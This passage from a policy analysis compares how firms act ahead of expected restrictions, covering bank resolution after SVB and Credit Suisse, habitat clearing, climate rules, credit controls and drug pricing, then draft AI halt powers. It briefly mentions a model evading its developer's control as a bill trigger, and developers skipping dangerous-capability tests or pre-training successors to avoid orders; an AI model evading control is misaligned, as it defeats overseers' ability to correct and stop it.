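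OLA covers bank holding companies and other financial companies, but not insured banks. The FDIC resolves insured banks under the older Federal Deposit Insurance Act, according to the law firm Freshfields. A 1991 law requires it to choose the method that costs the deposit insurance fund least, even if uninsured depositors lose money. The FDIC at first followed this approach with SVB. The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) reports that the agency moved the insured deposits to a new bank and told uninsured depositors to expect part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest.

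That policy lasted two days. On March 12, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which had $110 billion of assets and had lost a fifth of its deposits in a day. The same evening, federal officials announced that they would protect every depositor at both banks. They used the systemic risk exception, which waives the least-cost rule when following it would seriously harm the economy or the financial system. The exception requires two-thirds votes of both the FDIC's board and the Federal Reserve's board, and the approval of the Treasury Secretary, who must consult the President. The same officials would decide whether to use OLA on a large banking group.

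Officials acted because they feared the run would spread. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2023) describes the danger as withdrawals at other banks leading to a broader crisis that could hurt the real economy. In the FSB's account, officials worried less about the size of the two banks than about how many other banks had similar business models or funding.

Shareholders of both banks lost their investments, and most of the senior executives lost their jobs. FDIC staff expected bondholders and other unsecured creditors to recover nothing. Protecting the uninsured depositors cost an estimated $15.8 billion, including $14.2 billion for SVB. In a joint statement, reprinted in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023), officials promised that taxpayers would bear none of SVB's losses. The law requires the FDIC to recover the cost from other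 banks through a special charge.

First Republic Bank, which had about $230 billion of assets, failed on May 1, even though eleven large banks had deposited $30 billion with it in March to restore confidence. The FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank, which took on all of its depositors. The FDIC did not use the exception, and the sale cost the insurance fund an estimated $13 billion.

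The treatment of bondholders is mildly encouraging for OLA, which is meant to impose losses on the same kind of creditor while protecting depositors. But these were regional banks with few bonds outstanding compared with a GSIB, so wiping out their bondholders put little strain on anyone else. The treatment of depositors is less encouraging, because they were the creditors whose losses officials thought dangerous, and within a weekend officials gave up on imposing them.

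### Where depositors moved their money

Depositors at other banks also withdrew their money, without waiting to see whether the guarantee would cover them. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) uses records of payments between banks to identify 22 runs that March, most of them at banks that survived. A relatively small number of large depositors drove the runs, moving their money to the largest banks or out of the banking system. The unusual outflows were concentrated on Friday, March 10, and Monday, March 13, and stopped on March 14, according to a summary on Liberty Street Economics (2024). Officials announced the guarantee between the Friday and the Monday. It may have helped to stop the runs, but it formally covered only two banks, and the Federal Reserve announced a new program of emergency loans to banks at the same time.

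Around the time of SVB's failure, the 25 largest banks gained $110 billion of deposits while the others lost $236 billion, according to *A Case for AXI* (2025). *Flight to Safety in the Regional Bank Stress of 2023* (Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende, 2024) examined the shift using confidential weekly data on about 670 US banks. In the week ending March 15, deposits grew about 3 percentage points faster at banks with at least $250 billion of assets than at banks with less than $100 billion. In a typical week that year, deposits fell by less than 0.1 percent. Large banks did not attract this money by paying noticeably more interest. The gap remained after Caglio and colleagues controlled for banks' reliance on uninsured deposits and losses on bonds.

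Monthly data for banks with at least $100 billion of assets separate insured from uninsured deposits. In March, uninsured deposits grew 3.7 percentage points faster at GSIBs than at other banks, while insured deposits grew 3 points slower. These differences roughly canceled out, so GSIBs' total deposits grew no faster. Depositors who could lose money moved it to the biggest banks, while insured depositors had no need to. An FDIC study of the three failed banks, reported by Banking Dive, similarly found that customers with fully insured deposits generally did not run.

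Shareholders also came to favor the biggest banks. Choi and colleagues followed the share prices of 224 banks from February 1 to May 25, 2023. Banks with more than $1 trillion of assets did about 15 percent worse than the S&P 500, while every other size group averaged 29 to 34 percent worse. After controlling for bond losses, uninsured deposits and other characteristics, the largest banks did 20 percentage points better than the smallest. Banks with between $250 billion and $1 trillion had no significant advantage, even though they faced similarly strict rules. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest that investors may have been counting on an implicit guarantee for the largest banks.

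However, the two groups did not face identical rules. Every US bank above $1 trillion is a GSIB and has to hold extra loss-absorbing debt, which most banks in the next group down did not have to do. The largest banks are also few in number, and their shares would have benefited from the inflow of deposits whatever its cause.

None of this shows what people thought of OLA, because single point of entry is also supposed to keep large deposits at a GSIB safe. A company treasurer who moved $10 million from a regional bank to JPMorgan might have expected a bailout or trusted the FDIC's plan to work. Caglio and colleagues list resolution planning among the possible reasons depositors considered large banks safer.

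Either belief gives the largest banks an advantage over their competitors. *Flight to Safety in the Regional Bank Crisis of 2023* (Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, found that the banks with the largest outflows did not recover the money and that they cut their lending over the following months.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse's failure was closer to the situation OLA is designed for. It was a GSIB with 531 billion Swiss francs of assets, and officials had prepared a single point of entry bail-in. The Swiss regulator, FINMA (2023), blames the bank's decline on poorly executed strategy, repeated scandals and management errors. In October 2022, clients were withdrawing as much as 12 to 15 billion francs a day. A second run began on March 15, 2023, days after SVB failed, when Credit Suisse's largest shareholder ruled out investing more. The Swiss National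 Bank made 50 billion francs available that evening, but the withdrawals continued.

Swiss officials considered nationalizing the bank, resolving it or selling it to its larger rival UBS. They rejected nationalization early. On Sunday, March 19, they announced the sale, and the government issued an emergency decree so that neither bank's shareholders could vote on it. The table compares the result with the resolution FINMA had ready that day.

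| | Planned resolution | Sale to UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Receive UBS shares worth 3 billion francs |
| Holders of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, the first debt to absorb losses | Lose everything | Lose everything, about 16 billion francs at face value |
| Holders of bail-in bonds | Have their bonds converted into shares | Lose nothing |
| Depositors | Protected | Protected |
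| Public support | 100 billion francs of central bank loans, guaranteed by the government | Up to 250 billion francs of central bank loans, 100 billion of it guaranteed, and a guarantee of up to 9 billion against losses on some assets |

Shareholders got something while AT1 bondholders, who normally rank ahead of them, got nothing. The AT1 contracts allowed a full write-down if the bank received public support, so the rescue triggered these bondholders' losses. UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August 2023 and Credit Suisse repaid the government-backed loans, so the public carried a large risk but did not have to pay for losses. Böni and Zimmermann quote the Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, calling the deal "a bitter pill we had to swallow", much as Bernanke had described lending to AIG.

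The Swiss government avoided resolution because Credit Suisse was failing from a loss of customers' trust, and it doubted that converting the bank's bonds into capital would bring them back by Monday morning. The bail-in would have turned more than 50 billion francs of debt into capital and left the bank with top-quality capital equal to about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, far above the basic international minimum of 4.5 percent. Officials also feared that losses for bondholders would unsettle markets already shaken by the American bank failures. A sale to UBS showed customers immediately who would stand behind the bank.

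Others thought the danger was smaller. The FSB's reviewers interviewed 13 large global investors, who had generally expected a bail-in and thought Credit Suisse's problems were specific to the bank. The Swiss government's Expert Group on Banking Stability also found that most of the foreign officials and private institutions it consulted considered a global crisis much less likely than Swiss officials did. Nobody can check who was right, because the bail-in never happened. But the disagreement matters for credibility because it means officials may avoid using a resolution power even when many well-informed outsiders think it would be safe.

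### How European bondholders reacted

*The Credibility of Bail-In* (Di Stefano, Lengwiler and Rishabh, 2026) estimates how this decision changed investors' expectations. It uses about 700,000 daily observations of bonds issued by 94 banks in 22 European countries to compare three kinds of debt over the following year. AT1 bonds absorb losses first, then bail-in bonds, then senior bonds.

Bail-in bondholders lose money only if two things happen: the bank gets into deep enough trouble, and officials then choose to impose losses. A fall in either probability would lower the spread on their bonds. Di Stefano and colleagues separate the two by comparing the bonds with AT1 debt. Roughly,

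AT1 spread = a × L₁

bail-in spread = a × c × L₂

where a is the chance that AT1 holders suffer losses, c is the chance that bail-in bondholders then suffer them too, and L₁ and L₂ are the shares of their money that each group would lose. If banks simply become safer, a falls and both spreads fall by the same proportion. If the bail-in spread falls by more, c must have fallen, as long as L₁ and L₂ haven't changed.

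In the euro area, AT1 spreads fell by about 5 percent and bail-in spreads by about 13 percent. On this simple formula, c fell by about 8 percent (0.87 ÷ 0.95 = 0.92). It could have fallen by as much as 13 percent if AT1 spreads fell only because European regulators publicly promised that shareholders would lose money before AT1 holders did. In Switzerland, AT1 spreads rose by about 11 percent while bail-in spreads fell. Senior spreads hardly moved anywhere, which suggests that investors still thought banks were about as likely to fail as before.

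Another explanation is that investors had learned that a failing GSIB can find a buyer, making a bail-in unnecessary. Di Stefano and colleagues reply that this buyer needed a government guarantee. They add that if investors were expecting private takeovers, spreads should have fallen most at small banks, which are easier to sell. Instead, they fell most at banks with low credit ratings, whatever their size. The distinction also matters little for a bank's behavior, because bondholders who expect a subsidized takeover have as little reason to charge for risk as those who expect a bailout.

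Investors also seem to have paid less attention to risk. After the rescue, the response of yields to banks' earnings announcements fell by about a third for bail-in bonds and by about half for senior bonds. The result for senior bonds is puzzling, because their spreads had barely changed. It may reflect something other than lost faith in bail-ins, such as calmer markets.

Deen and Dimitrov (2026), in *Systemic at Home*, find no comparable break. They adapt Berndt and colleagues' method to the cost of insuring senior debt at 32 large European banks from 2008 to 2024. For banks whose assets exceed about half of their home country's GDP, this cost was at least 30 percent lower than for otherwise similar banks. The percentage discount has been roughly stable since about 2016. It shrinks when investors lose confidence in the home government's finances, as expected if it comes from the prospect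 of a government rescue. GSIB status made no difference by itself.

The two studies are compatible because Deen and Dimitrov look only at senior debt, the layer whose spreads barely moved after Credit Suisse. Together, the studies suggest that investors never stopped expecting governments to protect the senior creditors of nationally important banks, and that after March 2023 investors began to expect more protection for the creditors ranked just below.

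A single decision can therefore change expectations built up over a decade of legislation and planning. The size of the change is much less certain. If investors had put c at 50 percent before the rescue, these estimates would lower it to about 44 to 46 percent, a limited setback for bail-in. The 94 banks in the sample all reacted to the same event, so they don't provide 94 independent tests, and other news over the following year could have affected bail-in bonds in particular. Neither study covers American banks, whose bondholders would face different officials and a different law.

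### The official defense of resolution

Critics see Credit Suisse as proof that resolution powers are not credible. The Niskanen Center's *Bailouts forever* points out that Swiss authorities had said the too-big-to-fail problem was addressed, but then "engineered a bailout" at the first run on one of their global systemically important banks.

The FSB disagrees. Its review found that the plan was ready, that the bank had enough debt to convert, and that foreign regulators had confirmed they would support a bail-in. FINMA said it would have gone ahead with resolution that Sunday if the merger talks had failed. The FSB concluded that the Swiss authorities could have carried out the resolution but preferred another option.

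The FSB wrote the standard it was judging and consulted the authorities involved, so it was not a neutral reviewer. Its evidence still weakens the claim that nobody can carry out a bail-in at a GSIB, but it does little to counter the charge that officials won't want to. FINMA told the reviewers that resolution should always be a last resort, used only when nothing else would be equally stabilizing. A bondholder who takes this seriously should expect losses only if officials can't arrange a takeover, even with public money. OLA similarly requires the Treasury Secretary to find that no private alternative is available.

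The review also found practical problems. Switzerland had no permanent law providing public loans to a bank in resolution, so it had to authorize them by emergency decree. US securities law was another problem, because US investors held much of Credit Suisse's bail-in debt. Exchanging that debt for shares counts as a sale of securities, which the bank must either register or show to be exempt. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission thought it would be hard to prepare the necessary disclosures over a weekend.

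The FDIC's April 2024 account of how it would use OLA addresses some of these problems. The FDIC would not have to finish exchanging bonds for shares by Monday, because the bridge company could open immediately and the exchange could follow months later. OLA already has a source of public loans, the Orderly Liquidation Fund. The FDIC meant the account to give investors and foreign regulators well-founded expectations about what it would do, and so make the threat of losses more believable.

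The fund may be too small at first. Its initial limit of 10 percent of assets would be about 53 billion francs for a bank the size of Credit Suisse, whereas the Swiss made up to 250 billion available to Credit Suisse itself. The subsidiaries might also be able to borrow from the Federal Reserve, but a bank that was losing customers could need far more than the initial limit. A larger fund has a drawback, however. The economist Dirk Niepelt argues that the public backstop Switzerland plans to make permanent would subsidize large banks' borrowing and encourage them to rely more on debt.

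The consultancy Federal Financial Analytics criticized the plan in *FDIC Plan to Resolve GSIBs Fails to Answer Many Key Questions* (2024). Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, was also cautious, saying that the failure of a US GSIB would be "extraordinarily challenging under any circumstances", according to the ABA Banking Journal. The plan makes OLA look more usable than the Swiss procedure was in 2023, but it can't establish that a Treasury Secretary facing several failing banks would choose OLA over a sale to a stronger rival.

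### US resolution planning since 2023

The American failures exposed gaps in resolution planning for banks that are not GSIBs. SVB had filed its first resolution plan only in December 2022, and Signature's was not due until June 2023. Neither bank had to hold long-term debt that could absorb losses ahead of depositors. In 2023, US agencies proposed such a requirement for more banks. The FSB's *The importance of resolution planning and loss-absorbing capacity* (2024) cites examples of places that already apply one beyond GSIBs, including the European Union, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not the United States.

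In July 2024 the FDIC issued a final rule tightening its requirements for large insured banks' resolution plans (Federal Register 2024). Its later guidance relaxed them. According to Law360's *Key Aspects Of FDIC's Resolution Planning FAQ*, the agency will no longer find a large bank's plan lacking in credibility because of the strategy the bank chose. It also doesn't intend to check all of a bank's capabilities and projections, and will generally give at least three months' notice before testing them. The June 2026 proposal would relax the requirements further by cutting the required information by more than half.

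The events of 2023 give some support to asking banks for less paperwork. Al Arabiya reported that Credit Suisse had earned full marks for its resolution planning from FINMA only months before its rescue, and SVB's plan was still under review when the bank failed. The FSB thought it more important that a bank could quickly produce the information a buyer would need and keep its key staff. A shorter plan with serious testing might be better than a long one. But the FDIC has also limited its checks on those capabilities, which is harder to justify after 2023.

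These changes apply to insured banks and do not alter OLA's legal powers. They would matter most in another failure like SVB's, where a poorly prepared sale would again force officials to choose between imposing losses on depositors and invoking the systemic risk exception. For GSIBs, the strategy the FDIC published in 2024 gave creditors a clearer reason to expect losses, though the doubts Hill and Gould voiced in 2026 probably weakened it somewhat.

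## Evidence from other industries: how firms act when a restriction is expected

Banks had no reason to rush before OLA took effect, but landowners, coal producers and corporate borrowers have all had the chance to act before an expected restriction applied to them. Their responses ranged from clear-cutting forests to almost no change. Drug and oil companies that feared price controls instead held prices down, at least on paper.

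### Cutting timber before the woodpeckers arrive

The red-cockaded woodpecker lives in the pine forests of the southeastern United States and prefers to nest in trees more than 70 years old. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to harm the bird, and officials count damage to its habitat as harm. But the restriction covers only land where the woodpeckers already live. An owner whose pines have no woodpeckers yet can legally cut them down, which keeps the birds from moving in.

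Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, model the owner's choice. Let B be the value of the timber, A the smaller income the owner could still earn under the restriction (from raking pine straw, for example), and C the cost of cutting too early. Let g be the chance that woodpeckers arrive and d the chance that officials then find them. Cutting now earns B − C. Waiting earns (1 − gd)B + gdA on average. Cutting now is therefore better when

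gd × (B − A) > C

Suppose the timber is worth $100,000, the land would earn $10,000 if restricted, woodpeckers have a 20 percent chance of arriving, and officials have a 50 percent chance of finding them if they do. The owner then has a 10 percent chance of losing $90,000, an expected loss of $9,000, and should cut early if doing so costs less than that.

Actual losses could be larger, because guidelines from 1985 required owners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony, and protecting 200 acres meant giving up timber worth $30,000 to $200,000. Cutting early often cost little by comparison. Owners who care only about timber do best by cutting pines at 30 to 35 years, and many owners with older trees kept them for hunting or scenery.

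Lueck and Michael tested the model on 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina, which the US Forest Service surveyed in the mid-1980s and again about five years later. They measured the risk of regulation by counting the colonies within 5, 10 or 15 miles of each plot, because the birds may travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. The table shows the estimated chance that an owner cut the trees between the surveys, after controlling for the timber's value, species and growing conditions.

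| Age of the pines | No colonies within 15 miles | 171 colonies within 15 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 28% | 34% |
| 50 years | 44% | 51% |
| 70 years | 61% | 68% |

The higher figure of 171 colonies is the average for plots in the five counties with the most woodpeckers. Being in a place with many colonies rather than few also lowered the average age at which owners cut their trees by about three years. Lueck and Michael suspect that a few owners changed their plans a lot, while most didn't change them at all. If a tenth of owners cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years. One well-known landowner, Ben Cone, switched from cutting at 80 years to cutting at 40.

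They estimate that early cutting removed enough forest for 25 to 76 colonies, assuming the lost trees stood in large enough blocks and had woodpeckers nearby to occupy them. That is a lot, given that private land in the Sandhills, the part of the state with the most woodpeckers, had only 84 colonies in the early 1980s.

Lueck and Michael compared different places, not the same places before and after the law, so the Sandhills could differ from the coast in some way they didn't measure. The number of colonies within 5 miles also had no statistically significant effect, although the owners closest to the birds had the most to fear. Lueck and Michael's explanation is that some of those owners may already have had woodpeckers and so couldn't cut.

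Jonathan Adler, a law professor and critic of the Act, describes a study by Daowei Zhang that used different data and reached a similar result. Owners were 25 percent more likely to cut when they knew or believed that there were woodpeckers within a mile. Adler also describes how owners in Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, responded in 2006 after federal officials published a map of the local woodpeckers and said they would look for more habitat. The city issued 368 logging permits in eight months but few building permits, so most of these owners were apparently clearing land they had no immediate plans to build on.

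Businesses may respond more than individuals do to an expected restriction. Michael (1998), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, found that industrial landowners cut timber early to avoid the risk of regulation and that other private owners did not.

The effect also seems to have faded. Lueck and Michael (2004) found early cutting in data from the 1980s but little evidence of it in the 1990s. In between, officials drafted guidelines that roughly halved the land an owner had to protect for each colony. In 1995 they also started a "safe harbor" program, in which an owner agrees to look after the woodpeckers already on the land and faces no restrictions because of any that arrive later. According to News From The States, a participant can cut down the newcomers' nesting trees after giving officials 60 days to try to move the birds. The timing is consistent with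 these changes reducing early cutting, though other things may also have changed in those years.

Some landowners respond to the risk of regulation by keeping officials from learning what is on their land. Adler cites a survey of landowners in Colorado and Wyoming, where the government had listed a local mouse as endangered. Many refused to let biologists look for it. An AI developer might likewise avoid testing for a dangerous capability if a positive result could lead to a halt.

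### Building before the restrictions on habitat

In *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) studied land development around Tucson, Arizona, where the government was moving to protect the cactus ferruginous pygmy owl. Development of the owl's habitat sped up right after several events that were likely to alarm landowners. Overall, landowners developed habitat land about a year earlier than they otherwise would have. Habitat parcels also lost value when officials published the habitat map, so buyers apparently took the threat of restrictions seriously.

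Adler points out that officials listed the owl and published the proposed habitat months before any restrictions followed, which gave owners ample time to build. Even a year's difference matters, because a housing development is hard to undo once it is built on land that could have been protected the next year.

A clear announcement can cause a much faster rush. In 1999, state regulators in North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. Within a few months, landowners had drained 15 to 20 times as much wetland as they usually did in a year, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

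### Selling fossil fuels before climate rules

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued in 2008 that climate policy could cause a similar rush. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) summarizes the argument. Suppose a mine owner can make a $20 profit by selling a ton of coal today. At 5 percent interest, the owner will wait a year only if next year's profit will be at least $21. If the owner expects a carbon tax to cut next year's profit to $15, selling now is better. When many owners do this, coal gets cheaper, power plants burn more of it, and emissions rise before the tax takes effect. Sinn called this outcome the green paradox.

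Fuel prices seem to respond to expected climate laws. In *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, Norman and Schlenker (2024) studied the Waxman-Markey bill, a proposed limit on US greenhouse gas emissions that Congress debated in 2009 and 2010. When the bill's odds rose in a prediction market, the price of oil for future delivery fell. In an earlier draft, they concluded that passing the bill would have increased current oil consumption worldwide. They had to infer this from prices because the bill never became law.

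*Green Expectations* (Lemoine 2017) studies the 2010 collapse of the Senate's effort to pass a climate law. Coal futures prices then rose unusually fast, as they should if expected carbon pricing had been holding them down. The rise seems to have come from more coal storage, which makes sense if coal became worth keeping once a carbon price looked unlikely. Lemoine estimates that anticipation of the law may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010, even though the law would not have cut emissions until after 2013. That is a very small effect next to US emissions of more than 5 billion tons a year.

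Di Maria and colleagues tested the green paradox on a law that did pass, the Acid Rain Program, which the United States adopted in November 1990. The program capped power plants' emissions of sulfur dioxide, which comes from the sulfur in coal. The cap applied to the dirtiest plants from 1995 and to the others from 2000. If the green paradox held, coal prices should have fallen in the years before 1995, and the dirtiest plants should have burned more coal. They should also have burned higher-sulfur coal, because the owners of high-sulfur mines had the most to lose from the cap and so the most reason to sell early.

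Di Maria and colleagues studied monthly coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994. They found that prices on the spot market, where plants buy coal for immediate delivery, were about 9 percent lower in 1990–92 than in the three years before. This comparison has no control group, so something other than the expected cap could have lowered prices. Prices also recovered in 1993 and 1994, before the cap began. Di Maria and colleagues attribute the recovery to a long miners' strike. The discount on high-sulfur coal is better evidence because it grew by about 40 percent, which a general fall in coal prices would not explain.

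The dirtiest plants did not increase their coal use relative to plants in the same states that already had to meet stricter federal limits. The exception was a group that bought over 40 percent of its coal on the spot market. Its coal use rose by about 14 to 17 percent relative to the other plants facing the 1995 cap.

The third prediction failed. Starting in 1991, the dirtiest plants bought spot-market coal with *less* sulfur, apparently to prepare for the cap. The shift was larger in states where regulators had to approve a plant's compliance plan in advance.

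Mines may therefore have tried to sell early, but most of their customers couldn't or wouldn't buy more. Many plants already ran near full capacity, and most bought coal under contracts of about ten years. It also didn't make sense to expand an aging power plant to exploit four years of cheap coal. Di Maria and colleagues warn that conditions might be less favorable for climate policy, because countries without strict rules could use the cheaper fuel for a long time.

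### Borrowing before a standby power is used

These restrictions were either already in force or still becoming law. OLA and the proposed AI halt powers are instead standby powers, which officials can use without going back to the legislature. The United States once had a similar power over lending under the Credit Control Act of 1969, which allowed the President to authorize the Federal Reserve to restrict any or all lending to fight inflation. No president used it until Jimmy Carter did in March 1980 (Schreft, *Credit Controls*).

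Rumors began well before that. In December 1978 the *Wall Street Journal* quoted Alfred Kahn, who led Carter's campaign against inflation, as endorsing credit controls. Another official, Orin Kramer, warned in a memo that the remark would make some companies borrow sooner "out of fear that the 'window' will close". In early 1979, one financial analyst put the chance of controls at 40 percent and the editor of *Barron's* put it at 60.

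In February 1980, as talk of credit controls grew, the treasurer of a Pittsburgh company told the *Wall Street Journal* that he could "smell" them coming. He had phoned his bankers to speed up an agreement on $50 million of credit. Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told the Senate that month that controls could be counterproductive, because people who expect to lose access to loans want to borrow more now.

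Schreft draws on memos, testimony and news reports, which don't show how much extra borrowing took place. With inflation above 13 percent in 1979, companies had reason to borrow early even if they didn't expect controls. But the episode is the nearest parallel here to a halt power. The borrowers Schreft describes were reacting to talk of using the Act about a decade after Congress passed it, which suggests that a standby power can cause a rush years after its enactment.

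In theory, a standby power gives firms less warning than a new law. Carter's officials feared that asking Congress for the power to control wages and prices would lead firms to raise prices and borrow heavily before any controls took effect. Credit controls needed no such request, yet rumors about them had the same effect.

### Holding prices down to avoid a rule

Drug companies faced a serious threat of price controls in 1993. President Clinton had appointed Hillary Clinton to lead a task force on health care reform, and leaks that spring suggested it would limit drug prices. *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006) reports that drug companies' shares fell by over 40 percent relative to the market, by one measure, during the year the administration developed its plan.

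In 1990 the drug company Merck promised not to raise its prices faster than inflation, and at first no other major company followed. By March 1993 nine companies, including Merck, had made such a promise, and twelve more did so later that year. The industry's trade association also asked the Justice Department for permission to enforce a common limit, because doing so without permission risked breaking antitrust law. The department refused in October.

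The companies seem to have coordinated anyway. Ellison and Wolfram examined list prices for 106 of the best-selling prescription drugs from 1989 to 1996, counting each strength and package size separately. Of the 162 prices that changed in the six months to October 1993, 82 rose by about 4.2 percent. No other six-month period had such a large cluster.

In 1993, companies that sold more drugs used mainly by the elderly were more likely to choose a 4.2 percent price increase. They probably had the most to fear, because the government could have controlled their prices through Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. In 1992, before the threat peaked, similar companies had been more likely to raise prices by more than 4.2 percent. But the 1993 result is only weakly significant, and Ellison and Wolfram's other measure of vulnerability, the time left on a company's patents,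 had no clear effect on coordination.

This restraint was modest. Annual consumer price inflation had not been above 4 percent since July 1991, so a 4.2 percent increase was more than the companies had promised. List prices also differ from what buyers pay after discounts. In a separate set of data on antibiotics, Ellison and Wolfram found that changes in the prices buyers paid became somewhat more uniform in 1993, but showed no cluster comparable to the one at 4.2 percent. They raise the possibility that the companies wanted mainly to look restrained.

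Some evidence suggests that the restraint was real. An earlier paper by Ellison and Wolfram, *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, found that companies with longer-lasting patents and growing political donations slowed their price increases more than competitors did in 1992 and 1994. The most affected companies did not clearly make up for this with faster increases later. But nobody can say that restraint averted regulation. Clinton's plan, published in September 1993, left out direct price controls, and the entire reform failed a year later for many reasons.

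Major American oil companies may have held down some prices because of political pressure during the 1979 oil crisis. Erfle and McMillan (1990), in *Media, Political Pressure, and the Firm*, used television coverage as a measure of that pressure. When coverage was heavier, the major companies held down the price of home heating oil compared with less visible companies. Coverage had no such effect on the major companies' prices for residual fuel oil, which households don't generally buy.

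Ellison and Wolfram point out that heavy coverage could result from rising prices as well as cause restraint. Comparisons between companies help with this problem, since all of them faced the same crisis. In *Testing the Regulatory Threat Hypothesis*, Erfle, McMillan and Grofman (1989) found that foreign companies' heating oil prices in the United States did not respond to coverage. Their *Regulation via Threats* (1990) found that large, visible companies also held down the price of diesel when coverage was heavy, but less so when the government was busy with other issues or when trouble in the Middle East gave them another explanation for high prices. One would expect this pattern if the companies were trying to avoid regulation and adjusted their restraint to how likely it seemed.

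### Why some firms rush and others hold back

Lueck and Michael's inequality can be adapted to the other cases. A firm gains by rushing if

chance of the rule × loss avoided by acting early > cost of acting early

and by holding back if

reduction in the chance of the rule × loss under the rule > cost of holding back

A more credible threat of restriction makes rushing more attractive, but it doesn't necessarily make restraint more attractive. The appeal of restraint depends on how much the firm can change the chance of the rule. Four features of the rule and the industry largely determine whether firms rush or hold back.

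**Length of notice.** A firm can rush to act before a restriction takes effect only if it has enough time, and how much it needs depends on the action. A few months' notice is plenty for a landowner, who can hire someone with a chainsaw within weeks. Four years' notice was too short to justify expanding an old power plant. Longer notice also gives firms time to prepare to comply, as the plants that switched to cleaner coal did. The notice periods in AI bills should therefore be judged against how long it takes to train or release a model.

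**Grandfathering.** Acting early helps only if the firm keeps the benefit once the rule applies. Owners who had already cut their trees or built their houses were safe from the later restrictions. Exempting existing products or activities can also have a slower effect. According to Di Maria and colleagues, US air pollution rules from the 1970s set strict federal limits for new coal plants but not for existing ones, so companies kept old, dirty plants running longer. The safe harbor program instead used an exemption to protect owners who kept their trees, which removed much of the reason to cut them.

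A firm's response to an expected restriction depends partly on whether officials can later undo what it did. They can't restore a 70-year-old forest once it has been cut. Prices are easier to reverse, but the details of the rule still matter. Under a freeze at current prices, a company gains by raising them the day before, which is what Carter's officials feared. If the government might instead decide what a fair price is, as drug companies had some reason to expect in 1993, an early increase gains little and attracts attention.

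The cases differ in whether restraint could avert the rule. Drug and oil companies could hope that restraint would discourage politicians from acting. Coal mine owners could not hope for this by 1991, because the Acid Rain Program was already law. For owners of pine forests, restraint made restrictions more likely, because old trees attracted the woodpeckers that triggered them.

Even when restraint works, each firm would rather leave it to the others. Suppose 20 drug companies would each lose $100 million under price controls, and holding prices down costs a company $5 million and lowers the chance of controls by one percentage point. A company that does this alone spends $5 million to avoid an expected loss of $1 million, but if all 20 do it, each avoids an expected loss of $20 million for the same $5 million. This would explain why Merck was alone in 1990 and why the industry later asked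 to enforce a common limit. Ellison and Wolfram cite research by Stango that found a similar pattern in the credit card industry. When a card issuer announced a rate cut after Congress threatened to cap interest rates, its competitors' shares rose too.

A halt power could avoid this problem if officials issued each order against a single developer for its own conduct, because a developer would then protect itself by holding back. A bill to restrict the whole industry gives each developer much less reason to hold back.

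## Models of an AI developer facing a halt power, with the terms now before Congress

In the second half of 2026, members of Congress proposed several powers to halt dangerous AI models. In June, the government had already issued an order against Anthropic, a leading AI developer, without a law written for the purpose. How a developer would respond to one of the new powers depends mostly on a few terms, such as what triggers an order, how long it lasts and which models it covers.

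### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out these terms. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. It has five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

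The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- Give someone help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
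- Evade the control of its developer or user.

The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". The bill covers only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent for that. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

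A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must lift the order once the danger has passed.

Courts have a small role. No court can review a provisional order until a final order follows, unless the developer argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can block the final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge decides otherwise. Under OLA, by contrast, a judge reviews a contested seizure before it happens.

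An order also covers modified versions of the halted model, including versions the developer has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It covers new models trained largely on the halted model's outputs only if they are developed after the order arrives. A developer that expects an order therefore has a reason to train a successor before it arrives, but might not gain much, since the Secretary can add the successor to the order by name.

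Each violation of an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that committed one violation a day would owe at most $450 million for ignoring a 45-day order, which might be less than it earned by carrying on. But people who willfully violate an order could also face up to 10 years in prison, and a court must order compliance once the government has shown a violation. Open defiance therefore seems unlikely, and the main cost of a halt would be lost business.

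### The other bills and their chances

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, dates from the same day. It would require certain entities to maintain the technical ability to shut down certain technology, which would make a halt order easier to carry out.

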